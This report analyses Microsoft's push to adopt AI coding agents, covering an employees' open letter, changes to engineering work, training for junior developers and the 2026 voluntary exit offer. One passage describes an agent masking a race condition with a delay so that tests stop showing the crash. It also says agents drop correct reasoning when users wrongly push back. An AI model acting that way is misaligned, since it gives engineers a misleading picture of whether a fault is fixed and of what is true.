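Nadella spoke of "every part of Microsoft" as if each part had either changed or not. On the .NET team, a small minority of engineers made most of the requests to the agent, which suggests that use of the agent can vary as much within a team as between teams. Microsoft does not appear to have published adoption figures by division, so Nadella's remark is the main evidence that some parts lag.

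A team may also have good reasons for working in a way that seems outdated. The .NET engineers insist that an experienced person look at every change because so much other software depends on theirs. An executive who compared their merge count with Cowork's might conclude that they hadn't "got the memo", when in fact they had considered the new way of working and decided that part of it didn't suit their product.

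### The workers' letter

Kerr (2026) reports in *Joyless and demoralizing* that in early November a group signing itself "concerned Microsoft workers" addressed an open letter to colleagues and company leaders, objecting to the way the company was pushing AI on its staff. The letter, which the New York Times brought to wider notice, calls Microsoft's policy "speed-at-all-costs" and says enforced use of AI tools is making "our morale, work, and products worse".

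Kanchwala reports in *'Working Here Is Joyless & Demoralising'* that the signatories say Microsoft pushes staff to use AI in almost every part of their jobs, often with little training and no reason given except speed. They describe learning one new tool after another, repairing poor AI output and withdrawing features that don't work well. They also complain of heavy workloads, repeated reorganisations and the risk that AI will replace them.

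The letter's claims are allegations from an anonymous group. It's unclear how many people support the letter, and the group includes former employees and is open to contractors and interns. People who are content at work also rarely write open letters. But anonymity is understandable when the employer has just offered a quarter of its staff the chance to leave, and the signatories are describing conditions they would know first-hand.

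Microsoft's head of human resources, Amy Coleman, has conceded some of the same points. According to Sharma, she told staff in a 2026 memo about an employee survey that AI tools had relieved people of repetitive tasks but had also brought a feeling of intensity, pressure to work faster and uncertainty about the organisation. She promised more openness and clearer explanations of changes in strategy.

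The survey scores are much more positive than the letter. LatestLY's *Microsoft HR Chief Amy Coleman Promises Greater Transparency Amid Employee Concerns* lists 86% for the company's culture. Even the areas marked for improvement included scores of 80% for support with productivity and 81% for clarity about how a person's work connects to the company's goals. If those are shares of favourable answers, most employees do not find Microsoft joyless. But one in five of 223,000 people is about 45,000, so the letter could still be sincere. A company-wide average could also hide a very unhappy division.

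The letter covers much else, including climate promises, secretive data-center projects and contracts with US immigration enforcement and the Israeli military, but two of its demands concern the memo directly. The group wants employees to have a say in how Microsoft builds and uses AI, and it wants the company to stop rewarding or reprimanding them based on their AI use. Liuson's email and the reduced stock award suggest that some managers do this.

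Microsoft does not seem to have answered the letter in public. Nadella admitted on the podcast that Microsoft had started some early projects only because the technology was cool, and said it now allows no technical experiment that fails to bring customers definite value. The letter's signatories could probably accept that remark, but their account of features built and then withdrawn suggests that not everyone follows the rule.

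The dispute continues. What We Will's *Microsoft Workers Solidarity Call* invites Microsoft workers to an online meeting on December 7 about layoffs, working conditions and accountability for AI. One speaker, a video game worker, will talk about how forming a union improved job security.

### The engineer's changed job

Engineers who have "got the memo" specify what the software must do, set limits on what agents may change, and judge the results. None of this is new to the profession. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) points out that programming was always only one part of software engineering, alongside requirements, design, testing, security, maintenance and much else. Bozarth told Engineering Enablement that the ability to write a line of code never defined a great engineer. But engineers now spend less of their time writing code, and for many that means giving up the part of the job they enjoyed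 most.

Judging an agent's results takes more knowledge than it may seem to. Russinovich and Hanselman give the example of a program that crashed because of a race condition, a fault in which the outcome depends on which of two simultaneous operations finishes first. The agent's fix was to insert a short delay. The change in timing might stop the crash from appearing in tests, but the fault was still there. A beginner could easily have accepted the fix.

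When the engineer challenged it, the agent admitted that its reasoning was wrong. But agents will also abandon correct reasoning when a user wrongly challenges it, so an engineer can't tell who is right by pushing back and seeing whether the agent gives way. The engineer has to understand synchronisation, which keeps parts of a program from interfering with each other. Agents have improved since the two wrote this, and a current model may well get that bug right, but its mistakes will then be subtler.

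Setting limits raises the question of who answers for the software. Kohl and Carro (2026), in *When Code Becomes Abundant*, want the profession to organise itself around stating intent, controlling architecture and verifying results, and they name "accountability collapse" as the central risk of doing so. The Cowork team's figures show this risk. An engineer who types a bad line can explain it, but if an agent wrote the line, another agent approved it and a rule let it through, the engineer responsible may never have seen it. A team can still make someone answerable for each rule and each part of the product, but it has to do this before something breaks.

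The new job may soon change again. In 虎嗅网's translation, Nadella recalls programming on minicomputers, then on workstations at Sun Microsystems, and later at Microsoft. Tools and frameworks came and went, but the basic ideas of programming stayed much the same. Now, he says, even what a development tool is remains unsettled, and the next model could change everything again. He advises developers to ignore the grand pronouncements on social media, think of themselves as students again, and join a team that is really doing the work.

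That is good advice, but an engineer with a demanding product to maintain and no time set aside for learning will find it harder to follow, as the workers complain in their letter. When Microsoft cut 4,800 jobs in July, it denied that AI was the cause but spoke of how AI was changing work and stressed AI training (Endicott, 2026, *Microsoft cuts 4,800 jobs, says AI is changing how work gets done*). Microsoft does not seem to have published how many hours of training an ordinary engineer gets, though the figure would be useful.

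### Whether software engineering will "thrive"

Nadella told Sorkin that software engineering is "going to thrive". He might mean that there will be more of the work, that the people who do it now will keep doing it, or that it will become more valuable, which is the claim with the best evidence.

He said on the podcast that pay at Microsoft is rising very fast for systems engineers, infrastructure specialists and researchers who train models. He also said that one of the fastest-growing technical jobs is forward deployed engineer, someone who works directly with customers to get software running. Employers raise pay when they can't find enough people, so these specialists are doing well. But somebody who has spent ten years turning other people's designs into code can't become one of them in a few months.

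Whether there will be more engineers depends on demand for software. If agents double what each engineer delivers, Microsoft must need twice as much software to keep the same number busy. Some of that demand already exists. GitHub might never have started its move to Rust without agents, and the .NET team's agent worked through requests that had waited for more than two years. But the backlog is finite, and customers have limited money and patience for new software. Even if architecture and verification are most of software engineering, they may take fewer people than were needed when engineers also typed the code.

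More people can also do the simpler work themselves. On the OMR Podcast on March 1, Nadella said "anyone can be a software developer" with AI, although ITPro's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says 'anyone can be a software developer'* adds that he still considered skill and experience essential. An accountant who can build a small tool for the department no longer has to ask an engineer for it. This helps the accountant but not the programmer who used to build such tools. It may eventually bring engineers more work, because somebody will have to repair the tool when it breaks.

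It is reasonable to say that the profession will "thrive", but much too optimistic to say that everyone in it will. Companies need fewer people whose main skill is writing code to somebody else's design, which is the work beginners have traditionally started with.

### Training beginners

In 虎嗅网's version of the podcast, Nadella describes the slowdown in hiring juniors as temporary, part of a transition in which companies are still working out how to arrange their teams. He may be right, but his explanation is incomplete without a reason why companies would want beginners again after the transition.

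The old reason for hiring new graduates was that they could do useful work, such as small bug fixes and simple tasks, while they learned the product. Agents now do these tasks well. At .NET, the agent's best results were in cleanup and testing, the kind of work a team might give a new graduate.

Russinovich and Hanselman are less relaxed than their chief executive. They argue that agents give experienced engineers a boost but impose a "drag" on beginners, who lack the judgement to direct an agent or notice when it is wrong. This gives companies an incentive to hire seniors and automate the work of juniors. Each company saves money, but in ten years there will be fewer seniors for any of them to hire.

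InfoQ's *Microsoft's Russinovich and Hanselman Warn AI Is Hollowing out the Junior Developer* (2026) describes their article as a peer-reviewed opinion piece, and it deserves about the weight of one. Some evidence points the other way. In the trials that Cui and colleagues analysed, less experienced developers gained the most from AI. But those trials tested code completion, which helps people who already know what to write next and are slow at writing it. The user of an agent has to judge finished work, so it is quite possible that agents help seniors more, even though completion helped juniors more.

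Their remedy is to train beginners under preceptors, a term from nursing for experienced practitioners who supervise learners on the job. Hanselman returned to the comparison in September in an interview for Stiefel's *How Will We Train Developers If AI Does the Routine Work*. Each preceptor would guide three to five beginners inside a real product team for at least a year. The beginners would join in prompting, debugging and review, but their main task would be to learn. Coding assistants would have a mode for learners that gives them questions before it writes any code.

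The proposal needs many more senior people than the old system. Russinovich and Hanselman put the usual ratio at about ten beginners to one lead, so 1,000 beginners needed 100 leads. With three to five learners per preceptor, the same 1,000 would need 200 to 333 preceptors, who would also have to be good at teaching. LeadDev notes that the scheme may slow development at first, and the two engineers acknowledge that beginners initially reduce a team's capacity.

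The loss looks bearable for a single team. If one engineer on the Cowork team spent a third of the week on three learners, the team would lose about 3% of its capacity if it has 11 developers, and just under 4% if it has nine. At $300,000 a year, that engineer's time would cost $100,000, or about $33,000 for each learner, plus the learners' pay. Each learner's tokens could cost more than the engineer's time. Russinovich and Hanselman want the pairs to have "an effectively unlimited inference budget", and someone who used tokens at the rate of GitHub's port would use about $430,000 worth in a year. A learner would surely use far less, but even a tenth of that is $43,000.

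The harder problem is that the company paying for the training may not benefit from it. A beginner who has spent a year with a good preceptor is attractive to every competitor without such a programme. LeadDev therefore stresses that employers would have to see mentoring as a way to keep people. Otherwise, each has a reason to wait for the others to do the training.

Another difficulty is that the preceptors who assess learners would also read their conversations with the AI to find gaps in their knowledge. In a company where AI use can affect a review, a sensible beginner may avoid asking the AI questions that might look ignorant, which are the ones a learner most needs to ask. Microsoft could reduce the problem by keeping these conversations out of decisions on pay.

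### Jobs for young people

Studies disagree about how much AI has already hurt beginners' employment. Russinovich and Hanselman cite an estimate that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs, such as software development, fell by roughly 13% after the release of GPT-4, while senior roles grew. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported a larger gap in the Stanford paper *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. The researchers did not find that AI was displacing workers in general.

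Statistics Canada, however, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, as Head Topics reported in November 2026 in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. Hiring of young people in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else, such as a weak economy, caused at least part of the decline.

The two findings are compatible, since one concerns how many young people have jobs, the other concerns how many get hired, and they cover different countries. A poor market for all young workers can also hide an extra loss in a few occupations. The Stanford result is more relevant to software because it covers the most exposed jobs. But it can't show how much of the effect comes from AI already being able to do a junior's work and how much from employers expecting that it soon will. Employers who stop hiring because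 of that expectation may start again if the agents perform poorly.

Neither study covers Microsoft separately. If Nadella is right that the slowdown is part of a transition, the teams that have already changed should be the first to take on beginners again. The Cowork team has changed more than most, but many of its engineers are veterans, and nothing Microsoft has published about the team mentions a junior engineer.

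## The voluntary exit offer and the reasons given for it

While Microsoft works out how to train new engineers, it is also offering to pay some existing staff to leave. Amy Coleman, the head of human resources, announced the voluntary exit offer on October 26, 2026, in a message to employees that Microsoft also put on its blog. She wrote that people already considering a future elsewhere would have "a new choice to make that transition now with support". KIRO 7's *Microsoft offers ‘voluntary exit offer’ for thousands of employees* (2026) also quotes her as saying that the offer gives participating organisations "another way to adapt their workforce to changing needs".

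Coleman did not explain which needs had changed. *Microsoft Confirms About 60,000 Employees Eligible For Voluntary Exit Offer* (Millward, 2026) reports that her message did not mention AI. Journalists, analysts and Nadella have therefore supplied most of the explanations since.

### Who can take it

The offer covers employees in Canada, India, the United Kingdom and the United States who are at level 70 or below on Microsoft's internal scale. The scale starts at 59 for entry-level staff, according to John (2026) in *Microsoft’s 60,000-person buyout offer hints at a future with fewer workers*. Level 70 includes general managers and some vice presidents, but not corporate vice presidents, according to Stan (2026) in *Microsoft buyouts*. Microsoft set no minimum age or length of service, and said performance was not a factor.

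The head of each business decided whether its teams would take part. Microsoft has not published a list, but unnamed sources told Reuters and The Verge that the eligible groups include Copilot, CoreAI, Windows + Devices, Xbox, finance and human resources. Security, marketing, commercial business and quantum computing did not take part, nor did the sales organisation, some engineering groups and some data-center staff.

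John thinks this roughly shows where Microsoft wants to keep people, which is in building data centers, selling to businesses and keeping customers secure. That seems right, since a manager who is short of staff is unlikely to pay them to leave. But he also points out that the people who build Copilot can take the offer too, so it doesn't simply separate AI winners from losers.

### What it pays

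The package matches Microsoft's standard severance, as *Microsoft makes new ‘voluntary exit’ offer to about a quarter* (Bishop, 2026) reported on the first day. *Microsoft offers voluntary exit to 60,000 employees, no age or tenure bar* (MK, 2026) gives the details that Business Insider found in the offer documents. Employees up to level 64 get one week of base pay for every six months of service, and those at levels 65 to 67 get two weeks, with a cap of 39 weeks for both groups. The standard offer at level 68 is 12 months' salary. Stock awards continue to vest for six or 12 months, depending on length of service, and health insurance continues for a fixed period.

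On those terms, an engineer at level 63 with five years at Microsoft would receive ten weeks' pay, and one at level 66 with the same service would receive 20 weeks' pay. Employees would reach the cap after 19.5 years at the lower levels and just under ten years at the higher ones.

A spokesperson told The Register that Microsoft doesn't class the programme as a buyout, because it pays nobody more than standard severance to leave. That reasoning has some merit, but an employee who resigns would not normally get severance, so the offer does reward leaving, even for somebody who had already planned to go in January.

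The offer is less attractive to somebody who wants to stay but fears a layoff. If Microsoft later lays that person off on the same terms, they will have earned several more months' salary by waiting. Fear of layoffs should therefore push fewer people to accept than it would if the package were unusually generous, though some may worry that the terms will get worse.

Employees had until the first week of December to decide, and those who accept leave on December 31. Fortune published Arshad's article on December 2, around the end of the decision period, and it still used Microsoft's October forecast.

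Employment law could slightly delay the final count. When workers in a US group exit programme sign away legal claims, those aged 40 and over must get 45 days to consider the agreement and seven more to revoke it after signing, according to Human Resources Director's *Microsoft offers buyouts to 60,000 staff as AI costs mount* (2026). Forty-five days from October 26 is December 10, and someone who signed then could withdraw until December 17. If Microsoft's offer includes such waivers, as severance agreements usually do, the count may not be firm until the second half of December.

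### How it differs from a layoff and from the spring retirement programme

Microsoft chose which groups were eligible for the offer, but the people in them decide for themselves whether to leave, unlike in a layoff, where the company chooses which jobs and people go. Moran, an employment lawyer, told Fortune (2026) in April that layoffs can require an employer to assess each person's skills and performance to reduce the risk of lawsuits. A voluntary programme avoids these assessments and is kinder to loyal workers, but in her view the employer still ends up cutting jobs.

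In return, the employer gives up control over who leaves. The people with the best prospects elsewhere have the most reason to accept, and they may be the ones a team most needs to keep. Nadella said pay for systems engineers was rising very fast. An experienced engineer on an eligible team could collect several months' severance and start a better-paid job in January.

Microsoft had run a different voluntary programme in the spring, its first of that kind. It was open to US employees at senior director level or below whose age and years of service added up to at least 70. A 55-year-old, for example, needed 15 years at the company. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Offers Buyouts to About 7% of US Workers* (2026) reported that about 8,750 of Microsoft's 125,000 US employees were eligible. Staff on sales incentive plans could not apply, and eligible employees had 30 days to decide after receiving the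 details on May 7, according to the Washington Examiner's *Microsoft offers early retirement buyout as company invests heavily in AI*.

The retirement package was more generous. *Microsoft's Voluntary Retirement Offer* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a combination of severance, continued healthcare and accelerated vesting, which lets people receive stock earlier. Microsoft later said that more than 30% of those eligible had accepted. Thirty percent would be 2,625 people, and Millward's figure of around 3,000 would be 34%.

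### How many people may leave

The 60,000 people who can take the exit offer are 27% of Microsoft's 223,000 employees. A spokesperson told John that similar programmes in the industry have an uptake of around three to 5%, and that Microsoft expected less than 5%. The number of departures depends heavily on that rate:

| Share of eligible staff who accept | People leaving | Share of all staff |
|---|---|---|
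| 3% | 1,800 | 0.8% |
| 5% | 3,000 | 1.3% |
| 30%, as in the spring | 18,000 | 8.1% |

Millward calculates the last of these as a possible outcome, but the spring rate is a poor guide. Everyone eligible in the spring was fairly old, had worked at Microsoft for a long time, or both. Many probably had savings, and perhaps a retirement date in mind. Continued health insurance is also valuable to Americans who stop working before 65, when Medicare, the public scheme for older people, usually begins. The autumn group includes people in their twenties with three years' service and a mortgage ahead of them, who would get six weeks' pay. Some need their job to stay in the country legally. Many of the Americans who were most eager to retire had already left.

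Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told staff that she expected "very few people" to accept the exit offer. The company has a reason to forecast a low number, because it reassures the staff who stay and the customers who rely on them. But Hood also had to give investors a forecast of the quarter's costs, which EconoTimes reports includes an estimate for the offer, though she did not disclose the amount. The company's estimates can be wrong. The retirement programme cost less than it had expected, either because fewer people accepted or because each departure cost less.

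Even 3,000 acceptances would not mean 3,000 fewer employees in the long run. If 8% of the eligible staff would ordinarily resign or retire within a year, that is 4,800 people, more than Microsoft expects to take the offer. If most of those who accept would have left by next autumn anyway, Microsoft will have paid mainly for them to leave sooner.

### The July job cuts

On July 6, between the two voluntary programmes, Microsoft announced compulsory cuts of about 4,800 jobs, or 2.1% of its workforce, mostly in its commercial organisation and at Xbox. MK reports that 3,200 of them, or two thirds, were at Xbox. Microsoft said the creation of Frontier Co., a division that places engineers with customers, was also a factor.

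Coleman told staff then that "the roles eliminated today are not being replaced by AI", but added that "AI is changing how work gets done." Both statements can be true, because she ruled out only the direct replacement of workers by software. A company may also cut jobs because it wants different skills, has a product that sells badly or would rather spend the money elsewhere. The cuts were concentrated at Xbox, which supports her claim, since replacing people with agents across the company would have affected many kinds of team at once.

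If 3,000 people accept the exit offer, it and the July cuts would together remove 7,800 people, or 3.5% of the June workforce, within six months. Hiring would offset some of that. Microsoft had also moved more than 4,000 employees into new roles in the year to July, more than it expects to leave through the exit offer.

### Employees' choice

Nadella gave much the same explanation in both of his November interviews. He told Orosz that the offer was "mostly about letting everybody have more agency" to find places that made sense for their long-term economic opportunity in "a time of tumult". Kanchwala quotes both remarks in *'Plenty Opportunities Going Forward'*. At the DealBook Summit, Nadella said the aim was that "at least everyone felt like they had agency in making choices".

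The design of the offer partly supports him. It has no performance test, and a source told CNBC that Microsoft had no target number. Microsoft had also just learned that a richer package could persuade almost a third of a group to leave, yet it chose a less generous one. If it had wanted 18,000 people to leave, it would probably have offered more.

"Everyone" is wrong, because about 163,000 employees, or 73% of the staff, got no offer. A marketing manager or a security engineer who feels stuck can still resign, but without the severance. The head of each business decided whether its staff could have the offer, which would be odd if the main purpose were to give people agency. The needs of the business clearly determined who was eligible, much as Coleman wrote.

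The offer also fits poorly with Nadella's advice to people stuck in slow teams that "You can vote with your feet." Only people who leave the company receive the severance. The frustrated engineer he described would probably do better to transfer internally, and the offer doesn't make that easier. It also doesn't separate people who welcome AI from those who resist it, since an enthusiast on the Copilot team can accept on the same terms as a sceptic in finance.

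### Reorganisation around AI

At the summit, Nadella moved directly from discussing agency to discussing reorganisation, which he called hard but said "has to be done", according to KIRO 7's transcription. The station's report describes the whole offer as part of Microsoft's transformation around AI. But OPB's *Microsoft offers voluntary buyouts to a quarter of its workforce* (2026) reports that a Microsoft spokesperson had said in October that AI was not driving the exit programmes.

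The two accounts are compatible if the spokesperson meant that agents would not take over the leavers' jobs, and Nadella meant that he wanted room to arrange teams differently. Microsoft has been moving jobs towards AI. The Next Web's *Microsoft offers voluntary retirement to 7% of US workers* reports that the company froze hiring in March but exempted its AI teams. When a post in a finance department falls vacant, the department's head can hire somebody who can build and supervise agents, or leave the post empty and see whether the remaining staff can manage with the help of agents.

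Some of the reorganisation may have little to do with how people use agents. Copilot's head was merging its consumer and business teams in the summer, and such mergers usually leave some jobs duplicated.

The problem with this explanation is that a company reorganising through a voluntary offer can't fully control who leaves. A manager who wants to keep two architects and part with two testers may find that the architects accept the offer and the testers stay. Microsoft may have decided that losing a few people it wanted to keep was acceptable if it avoided another round of compulsory cuts.

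### The cost of data centers

Much of the press connects the offer with Microsoft's spending on AI. Arshad reports that the company spent $115.9 billion on equipment in the fiscal year that ended in June. Millward reports that it expects total capital spending, a broader category, of $175 billion in 2026. *Microsoft Offers Buyouts to 60K Employees, But Expects Low Uptake* (Bramwell, 2026) describes Microsoft as trying to control its labour costs without layoffs. The investment bank KeyBanc thinks Microsoft is protecting its profit margins as infrastructure gets more expensive.

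Savings from the exits could not pay for the data centers. If 3,000 employees left and each cost $300,000 a year, the figure used earlier for an engineer, Microsoft would save $900 million a year, less than 1% of what it spent on equipment. Many of them would cost less than that, particularly in India, and severance would reduce the first year's savings. Even dismissing the entire staff, at $300,000 each, would save $67 billion, not much more than half of the equipment spending.

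Equipment purchases reduce margins gradually, because a company spreads their cost over the years it expects to use the equipment. If the equipment lasts six years, last year's purchases add about $19 billion a year to Microsoft's costs. The savings from 3,000 departures would offset roughly 5% of that, and those from 18,000 would offset 28%. Cost would therefore be a much stronger explanation for the offer if uptake were as high as in the spring. At the rate Microsoft expects, the offer is worthwhile for a finance chief seeking many small savings, but it cannot be the main saving.

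Microsoft is under some pressure to find savings. Its free cash flow, the money left from its operations after capital spending, was $19.64 billion in the second quarter of 2026, down 23% from a year earlier, according to CNBC figures cited by Human Resources Director. Saving a quarter's pay for 3,000 people would offset about 4% of that drop of nearly $6 billion. But Microsoft was still generating a lot of cash, while Alphabet and Amazon had negative free cash flow. It can afford its present staff, so any decision to employ fewer people would be a choice about where the money earns most.

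KeyBanc also points to Microsoft's rising revenue per employee, which reached $1.5 million last fiscal year. Some of this growth may come from more productive staff, but a company that rents out computing power can also raise the figure by buying more machines. The increase is therefore weak evidence that Microsoft can more easily manage without its employees in finance or Windows.

The choice of units fits the cost explanation reasonably well. Microsoft is protecting the people who bring in sales and run the data centers, while offering exits in support functions such as finance and human resources. Copilot fits less well, because it is one of the products that AI spending is supposed to make profitable.

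### Hiring during the pandemic

Joseph Phillips, an economist at Seattle University, told John that any discussion of Microsoft's plans should start with its recent growth. The company had about 144,000 employees in 2019 and 228,000 in 2024, an increase of 58%. Some of the added employees came with the games company Activision Blizzard, which Microsoft bought in 2023. A company that grew so fast probably hired some people it would not hire today.

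That growth helps explain the exit offer, but Microsoft has hardly reversed the growth. Phillips counts about 20,000 announced layoffs since 2024. Those alone would have left 208,000 employees, but Microsoft had 223,000 in June, so it must have hired at least 15,000 people on top of those who replaced ordinary leavers. Phillips said "they have been hiring while they have been laying people off."

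The terms are also aimed more at long-serving employees than at recent recruits. Severance grows with service, so somebody hired at a junior level in the autumn of 2021 would get ten weeks' pay, while a colleague who joined in 2006 would get the maximum. An offer designed to undo pandemic hiring would have given recent recruits more.

### What would tell the explanations apart

Reorganisation and cost control seem to explain best why Microsoft made the offer where it did. Employees' own plans will decide who accepts, and the growth since 2019 gave managers more people to rearrange. But all four explanations fit an offer that a few thousand people accept, and more of Nadella's interviews would not settle how much each of them matters. What Microsoft does with the empty posts would be more useful:

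| Main reason for the offer | What would probably happen to the vacated jobs | Where staff numbers would fall |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' choice | Managers refill most of them with similar jobs | Nowhere in particular |
| Reorganisation around AI | Managers replace them with different jobs, often in other teams | Teams that have changed how they work |
| Data-center costs | Managers leave most of them empty | Support functions and products that earn little |
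| Pandemic hiring | Managers leave most of them empty | Units that grew fastest after 2019 |

Microsoft's next annual headcount, for June 2027, will provide slight evidence about whether cost was the main reason for the offer. A total near 223,000 would make that less likely, and a fall of 15,000 would make it more likely. Identifying a reorganisation would require figures by unit and type of job, some of which may already exist. If Microsoft asked departing US employees to sign waivers, it had to give those aged 40 and over written information about the job titles and ages of the people it selected. An internal document with a savings target or a planned team size would be stronger evidence of the reason.

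### Whether layoffs will follow

Phillips does not think the offer is a sign of major downsizing. He has no evident stake in the company, and Microsoft's record of hiring during its layoffs supports his view. Even if he is right, people could still lose their jobs. Microsoft could dismiss 5,000 people next year and hire 5,000 others, which would not shrink its workforce but would be a disaster for some of those dismissed.

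GamingBolt's *Microsoft is Providing a “Voluntary Exit Offer” to Around 60,000 Employees* gives a more pessimistic account, describing a company that seems to be preparing for layoffs that could affect almost a quarter of its workforce. This confuses the employees eligible for the voluntary offer with those who might be laid off. Layoffs on that scale would be more than three times the 18,000 Microsoft announced in 2014.

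A better argument for expecting layoffs is that Microsoft announced the July cuts only 74 days after its last voluntary programme, the retirement offer announced on April 23. Moran's description of voluntary exits as a way to cut staff fits that sequence. But GeekWire reported that the retirements had reduced the number of layoffs Microsoft needed, so a voluntary programme can replace some compulsory cuts even when others follow. One case is also not enough to show a pattern. Microsoft made large cuts in 2023 and 2025 without any voluntary programme of this kind, so another round in 2027 would not by itself prove that the exit offer had been a first step towards it.

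Nadella has declined to promise that there will be no layoffs. A careful chief executive would avoid such a promise even with none planned, so his refusal is weak evidence either way. Employees can reasonably conclude only that he has left the possibility open.

### Whether the Cowork team influenced the offer

The quoted statements by Coleman, Hood, Nadella and Microsoft's spokespeople do not show that the Cowork team caused the offer or shaped its terms. Coleman did not mention AI in her announcement. Nadella brought up the team more than three weeks later and did not describe it as the reason for the offer.

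Microsoft made finance and human resources eligible for the offer but left out security and some of its engineering groups. A plan to copy Cowork would concentrate on software teams, so the list of eligible groups does not look like part of one.

The example may still have influenced executives in private. Microsoft had been describing Cowork's small core team in public since July, and its leaders surely knew about it when they planned the offer. If they thought similar teams could run other products, they could have been less worried about losing people. But showing this would take planning documents or testimony from someone involved, and Nadella's choice of example in November is not enough to show it.
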